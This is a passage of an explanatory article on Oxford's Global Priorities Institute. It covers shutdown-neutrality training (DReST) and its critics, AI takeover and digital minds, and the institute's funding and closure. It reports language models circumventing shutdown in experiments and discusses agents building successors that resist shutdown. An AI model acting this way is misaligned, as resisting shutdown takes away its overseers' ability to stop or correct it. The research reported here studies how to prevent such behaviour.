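An agent that blocks the button loses a coin however long the trajectory turns out to be, and the only benefit is that the longer trajectory becomes more likely. The new agent gives that benefit no weight, so it leaves the button alone. If an agent lost nothing by blocking the button, the rule would not forbid it.

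### The gridworld experiment

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce such preferences in very simple agents in a gridworld, a small maze of squares. In their main example, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds 4 more. The maze contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The best an agent can do in a short run is take the 2-coin, but in a long run it can take the 3-coin.

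An ordinary reward for coins teaches the agent to press the button every time. The researchers instead grouped the runs into batches of 64 and cut the reward for lengths that the agent had already chosen often in that batch. They called this Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. In run *i* of a batch, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *N* is the number of earlier runs of the chosen length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect at that length. The researchers set λ to 0.9. Suppose the agent's first two runs were both long. In the third, another long run multiplies the reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't tell which run it is in or remember the earlier ones, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose the length at random, as if tossing a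 coin, and then collect as much as it can.

The researchers trained ten agents with each kind of reward, for 131,072 runs per agent. They scored neutrality by how randomly an agent chose between lengths, from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). They scored usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. DReST agents scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0.20 and 0.94. A neutrality of 0.20 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

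One practical worry is that nobody will know *m*, the best possible result for each length, outside a maze. The researchers therefore dropped *m* from the formula and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values between 0.1 and 10, so the method tolerates fairly large errors. Even at a score of 0.5, an agent chooses the less favoured length about 11% of the time.

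Thornley and colleagues published the paper in a machine-learning journal in December 2025, after Thornley had moved to MIT. In a follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 new ones. On the new mazes, the DReST agents were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The ordinary agents had done better on the training mazes, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from learning those mazes too specifically (overfitting).

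In a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team used DReST to train two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team then gave the models a kind of choice they had not seen in that training. As in the coin example, delaying shutdown would raise the expected score but lower the score for each possible length.

| Model | Measure | Before DReST | After DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
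| Qwen | Probability of choosing a longer trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen | Probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% |
| Llama | Probability of choosing a longer trajectory | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Llama | Probability of paying to delay shutdown | 42% | 23% |

The second measure matters more, because real agents will rarely know exactly how long each option will let them run. Thornley's team had argued that an agent with no preference between lengths would not give anything up to change their probabilities, just as a person who chooses to toss a coin wouldn't then pay to bias it. They admitted this was somewhat speculative. The new results only partly support the argument, since the models still had a 23% to 30% probability of choosing an option that a fully neutral agent never would. Llama also overgeneralized and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when the delay improved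 its score at every length.

### Objections to the shutdown work

Thorstad, who had criticised longtermism while at GPI, argued that Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street but still prefer to drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an AI agent that cares at all about human preferences may want to comply.

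Thornley and colleagues had already considered a design of this kind. They objected that it works only if the agent's goal is to give its user what the user wants, and so seems to require solving the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. Thorstad replied that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument for existential risk, but it is less damaging to the training proposal, which Thornley's team offered as a backup in case an agent's goals turn out badly.

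Experiments on language models offer some support for both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models completely stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply.

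So models can resist shutdown just to finish a task, much as the theory predicts, but clear instructions remove most of the resistance. Thorstad noted that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He concluded that the study provides little evidence about whether future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

His other complaint is that DReST agents perform worse. In the gridworld, ordinary agents nearly always collect 3 coins, while DReST agents split their runs between 2 and 3 and average about 2.5. The usefulness score doesn't show this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the agents would still choose it only half the time. Thornley's team can answer that agents in the real world wouldn't choose at random like this, because they would treat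 the chances of each length as fixed and work well whatever happened. But such an agent would still make no sacrifice to keep running, even when its users would want it to.

An agent might also build other agents that do resist shutdown. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers conceded that the proposal doesn't rule this out. But exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and the agent would not go to any trouble to hide its attempts to build different ones, so people would be more likely to notice them.

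Other researchers have tried to prove theorems showing that most possible goals would lead an agent to avoid being shut down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) includes the separate objection that a fact about most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave, because training doesn't pick values at random. Thorstad had criticised such theorems in a GPI working paper in 2024.

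### Self-improvement, takeover and growth

Thorstad's 2022 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* challenges the growth assumptions behind the idea that self-improving AI systems would quickly become far more intelligent than people. A simple calculation shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% better. If every round takes a month, capability doubles in a little over seven months. If the first round takes a month but each later one takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, ten rounds take about 85 years and capability rises only 2.6 times. If better systems make each round shorter, growth accelerates.

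Which pattern holds is an empirical question. In 2024 the institute still listed as an open question whether tasks that AI cannot automate would prevent explosive economic growth. In 2026 Thorstad still counted his paper among the empirical arguments against prioritizing existential risk. But its argument dates from 2022, before the models in Schlatter's study, and can't show on its own that progress since then will slow.

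Adam Bales, a GPI philosopher, studied what would have to be true for AI to take over. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), he examined the link between AI systems gaining power and humans losing it. He also questioned whether advanced AI would behave as if it maximised expected utility. The usual argument for this view is that an agent with any other preferences could be led through a series of trades that leave it worse off. Capable agents will therefore avoid such preferences. The argument also matters for Thornley's proposal, because an agent with incomplete preferences does not maximise a single utility function. If the argument succeeded, a capable agent might abandon the preferences that make it safe.

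Economists at GPI and elsewhere asked whether the benefits of AI could justify its dangers. Chad Jones, a Stanford economist who had given one of GPI's annual lectures, addressed this in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024). The answer depends largely on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. Suppose a life at today's income is worth 1, and no amount of extra income could raise that above 1.25. Then even unlimited growth would not justify more than a 20% risk of extinction, because an 80% chance of a life worth 1.25 is worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the same as life today. If the value of income had no upper limit, enough growth could justify almost any risk. Both calculations leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction worse.

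### Digital minds

GPI researchers also studied what people might owe to "digital minds", a term they used for possible AI systems whose experiences or interests matter morally. The philosopher Bradford Saad and a co-author examined conflicts between making AI safe and treating it ethically. For example, developers might train a system to value serving people above its own welfare, and never let it consider other values. This could make the system safer, but it might be wrong to treat a being with the mental abilities of a person this way. Bales argued against creating such willing servants.

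Political rights raise a similar conflict. In the Global Priorities Institute's philosophy agenda, the researchers noted that digital minds able to copy themselves quickly and cheaply could start an arms race for votes. A group of 1,000 that doubled every day would exceed a billion in 20 days. But if digital minds had the moral status of people, some limits on their reproduction or political speech would be unjust. The researchers suggested that societies might need new kinds of institution and developers might need to choose carefully which kinds of mind to create.

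All this depends on whether AI systems can be conscious, and theories of consciousness designed for humans often don't answer that question. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious if the brain broadcasts it widely to other systems, such as those for memory and speech. Nobody needs to specify how widely for a typical human, but the threshold may determine whether an AI system with only a few connected parts counts as conscious under the theory.

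Patrick Butlin, another GPI philosopher, co-wrote principles for responsible research on AI consciousness and, with nine others, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). Caviola studied public attitudes on the subject, including people's reluctance to harm AI, and worked with Saad on a survey of experts about how digital minds might emerge. GPI dates several of these psychology papers to 2025, its last year.

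## The last months and the closure, 2024–2025

On 1 December 2024, Eva Vivalt announced her resignation in a comment on an online forum, where the Global Priorities Institute had released its new research agendas two days earlier. She told a reader that she was leaving for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, the philosopher who had written on AI takeover, would be Acting Director "in the interim". She gave no leaving date. Vivalt had kept an academic post at the University of Toronto, with some teaching duties.

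Vivalt evidently expected GPI to appoint another Director, but there is no sign that it did. In early 2025, GPI's team page listed Bales as Assistant Director (Philosophy) and Andreas Mogensen as Director for External Academic Engagement, but no Director. Nobody held the economics post matching Bales's. The board of advisers had shrunk from ten members in 2022 to seven and no longer had a listed chair.

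In April 2025, Reuben College's profile *Adam Bales* gave Bales the same title. He was also a research fellow at the Oxford college. The EA Forum's volunteer-edited index page for GPI still listed Vivalt as Director in May 2025, which looks like an oversight.

It is therefore unclear who formally ran GPI in July 2025. It was most likely Bales, because Vivalt had named him and there is no record of anyone replacing him. GPI had also made an Assistant Director its temporary head before, when Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan took over from Hilary Greaves. The two websites may have kept Bales's permanent title. But the only evidence that he was to be Acting Director is Vivalt's comment, which dates from eight months before GPI closed.

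### Open Philanthropy's later grants

After its founding gift and a further grant in 2020, Open Philanthropy made GPI four more awards, worth about £8.9 million in total.

| Awarded | Pounds | Dollars | Stated term | Paid via |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 | $3,333,997 | Four years | University of Oxford |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 | $2,296,001 | Two years | Not stated |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 | $2,506,291 | Not stated | Effective Ventures Foundation |
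| October 2023 (two grants) | £2,395,000 | $3,078,461 | Not stated | Effective Ventures Foundation and University of Oxford |

In July 2025, the month GPI closed, Open Philanthropy listed no grants to the institute after the October 2023 award.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding GPI changed over the years. It counted its first grant as support for effective altruism, placed the 2021 grant under its efforts to increase the number of people researching humanity's long-run future, and filed the 2022 grant and both 2023 awards under global catastrophic risks. The October 2023 award was for operating costs. The changes in category may reflect a reorganisation at Open Philanthropy more than a new view of GPI.

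If the 2021 grant's four-year term began when it was awarded, it ended in June 2025, a month before GPI closed. On the same assumption, the 2022 grant ended in August 2024. These dates are consistent with GPI running out of money, but also with GPI having stopped applying for grants for some other reason, because a list of awards does not show whether any applications were refused.

Oxford required GPI to fund each contract in full in advance, so any shortage of money would have taken time to show. If new grants stopped, existing staff could stay until their contracts ended, and recruitment would suffer first.

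### The argument about the budget

On 30 November 2024, a reader of the new agendas asked how GPI could broaden its research on what seemed to be a shrinking budget. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had given GPI roughly $3 million about every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, but had listed no grants to it in the year since. GPI had not run its fellowship that year either, and she had the impression that it had put postdoctoral hiring on hold. Her summary of the grants was roughly right, as the three awards were six and eight months apart and ranged from $2.3 million to $3.1 million.

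Vivalt replied the next day that "the funding environment is not as free as it was previously", and that this called for some different decisions. But she thought the reader's message was misleading and worried that it would start inaccurate gossip. She explained that Open Philanthropy was not GPI's only funder, that a grant could pay for work many years ahead, and that the dates on the funder's website did not match when GPI applied for or received the money. The reader apologised and added a correction to her comment.

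Vivalt's objection to the inference is sound, because an institute that receives several years' funding in 14 months can safely go a year without a new grant. She also knew GPI's accounts, unlike the reader. But she gave no figures for the other donors and did not address the point about postdoctoral hiring. These omissions prove little, because she had said she would not correct every inaccuracy.

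GPI showed other signs of contraction. It advertised no vacancies on its *Current job openings* page, though it added that it regularly recruited for five kinds of research post. It had awarded the Parfit and Atkinson scholarships every year from 2019 to 2023 but offered none in 2024.

Vivalt said that GPI had skipped the 2024 fellowship for other reasons and that the money saved was a side benefit. GPI planned to run the next fellowship in 2025. The fellows' stipends were to come from the Forethought Foundation, a research centre that William MacAskill started in 2018 and that worked closely with GPI. The foundation shut down in 2024, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, so the 2025 fellowship needed another source of stipends. It is unclear whether GPI found one.

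The number of researchers, however, had barely changed. In early 2025, a few months before it closed, GPI listed 16 researchers on its team page, including Bales and Mogensen. It had reported 15 full-time researchers for 2020–21, though some of the 16 may have been part-time.

### What the charity accounts add

Some of GPI's money passed through Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, which kept a separate fund for the institute. The charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* and *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) show what went into and out of the fund over three years.

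| Year to 30 June | Opening balance | Net income | Spending | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −£963,621 | £2,067,189 | £1,093,369 | £50,199 |
| 2024 | £50,199 | £932,564 | £222,589 | £760,174 |
| 2025 | £760,174 | −£487,802 | £4,213 | £268,159 |

A transfer of £40,000 from elsewhere in the charity accounts for the difference in the first row. That year's income almost equalled Open Philanthropy's February 2023 grant of £2,065,000, but nearly half of it went to clear the earlier deficit and so did not fund new work.

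The negative income of £487,802 in the last year is harder to interpret because Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) did not break it down. The charity deducted charges for its central services from the income of the projects that used them. The sum could be such charges, money that the charity returned or redirected, or both.

A month before GPI closed, the fund still held £268,159, enough for about three months at the 2022–23 rate of spending. The balance and the fall in spending don't show GPI's overall finances, because the university received other grants for the institute directly.

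The charity was also winding down. In November 2023 its trustees decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, and they expected the charity to close at the end of that process. It shared offices with GPI at Trajan House, and during its last year alongside GPI its future lease commitments fell from about £3.5 million to £55,261. It transferred one lease during that year and another afterwards, but did not name the buildings.

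This is a poor explanation for the closure, though it may have inconvenienced GPI. GPI belonged to the university, which could accept grants for it without the charity's help. Several of the charity's own projects, including 80,000 Hours, became independent in the same period and continued operating.

### The closing statement

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. In its closing statement, the institute said it expected interested researchers to continue many threads of its work. It gave no reason for the closure and did not say who made the decision or when. The rest of the statement lists the institute's achievements, including 20 academic workshops and 14 placements for alumni of the economics predoctoral programme.

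No public explanation of the closure has come to light from the University of Oxford, the Faculty of Philosophy, Open Philanthropy or GPI's former staff. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) recorded only that GPI had ceased operations. GPI had used the EA Forum since 2017 to publicise its jobs, plans and papers, but in June 2026 the forum's index contained no announcement of the closure. GPI's last post there, on 21 January 2025, summarised a paper by Mogensen.

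The best-supported guess is that GPI closed for lack of money. Open Philanthropy listed no new grant to it for 21 months, Vivalt acknowledged that money was tighter, and GPI had stopped offering scholarships. But Vivalt also rejected the inference that the budget was shrinking, and how much GPI received from other donors is unknown. Any shortage could also have resulted from an earlier decision to close.

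GPI lost its Director eight months before it closed, and the vacancy may also have contributed to the closure. A funder or faculty might have hesitated to commit money to an institute without a Director, but there is no direct evidence that any did. Vivalt's personal reasons for leaving are not evidence that she knew of a plan to close GPI, and her reference to an interim head suggests that she did not.

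Vivalt's December comment is weak support for the view that GPI closed because it had done its job. She took the spread of research to other universities as a sign that the field had matured, and founding a field had been one of the institute's aims from the start. But she was describing how GPI would operate in future, and she expected most of its impact to come from work with outsiders.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

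GPI was the second institute in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy to close in less than 16 months. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which had once housed GPI, shut on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. FHI's closure is much better documented than GPI's. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, includes statements from both sides.

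FHI's leaders blamed the faculty. They said that a freeze on fundraising and hiring began in 2020, and that in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom complained of "administrative headwinds" and pressure to conform. Anders Sandberg, a former senior researcher at FHI, described a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy. In its final report, FHI also admitted that it had put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty.

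A spokesperson for Oxford confirmed to Cherwell that the university had decided to close FHI and thanked its researchers, but gave no reason. The newspaper also mentioned the scandal over a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996, and the arrest for fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism. Neither FHI's leaders nor the university gave these as the cause in the statements Cherwell printed.

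The faculty does not seem to have closed GPI in the same way as FHI, since GPI was still free to hire and raise money, which FHI could not do. GPI hired postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 2021 and 2023. Open Philanthropy routed its June 2021 grant to GPI through Oxford, along with part of its last award in October 2023. By then FHI's freeze had lasted about three years.

Relations could still have soured after October 2023. A pause in postdoctoral hiring would fit that, but it would fit a shortage of money equally well. The faculty must have had some part in closing its own institute, if only in the paperwork, but nobody at GPI has publicly accused it of forcing the decision. Fear of the university does not obviously explain the GPI staff's silence, since FHI's staff spoke openly about their grievances, though people who still want to work at Oxford have more reason to be careful.

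### Where the people and the work went

Many of GPI's researchers had left well before it closed. By early 2025, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad were assistant professors at Vanderbilt University, Christian Tarsney was a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, Philip Trammell was at Stanford, and Mattie Toma was an assistant professor at Warwick Business School. GPI still listed all five as affiliates. Its outside researchers therefore did not depend on the Oxford office for their jobs, which gives the research some protection now that the office has closed.

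Greaves stayed at Oxford, Thornley moved to MIT, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had already gone to Open Philanthropy. Bales held his research fellowship at Reuben College while he was at GPI, and his next post is unclear. It is also unclear where Mogensen and several others who were at GPI near the end went next, including Lucius Caviola, Bradford Saad and Teruji Thomas.

MacAskill co-founded Forethought Research, which studies how to manage a possibly rapid transition to a world with AI systems far more capable than people. The EA Forum treats it as a separate organisation from the Forethought Foundation, which had worked with GPI. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), which had housed the Forethought Foundation, describes the two as a single project that changed its focus and became independent on 28 February 2025. On either account, MacAskill had a base outside the university for work on AI five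 months before GPI closed. Forethought has a narrower subject than GPI and no place in an Oxford faculty, so it is not GPI's successor.

GPI left its three research agendas and its list of publications online for others to use. Some of the papers were still awaiting publication, including Trammell's survey with Anton Korinek of how transformative AI might affect economic growth. Thornley's collaborators continued the shutdown experiments. GPI invited readers to sign up for news of "any future research endeavours" that might continue its mission, but did not name any.
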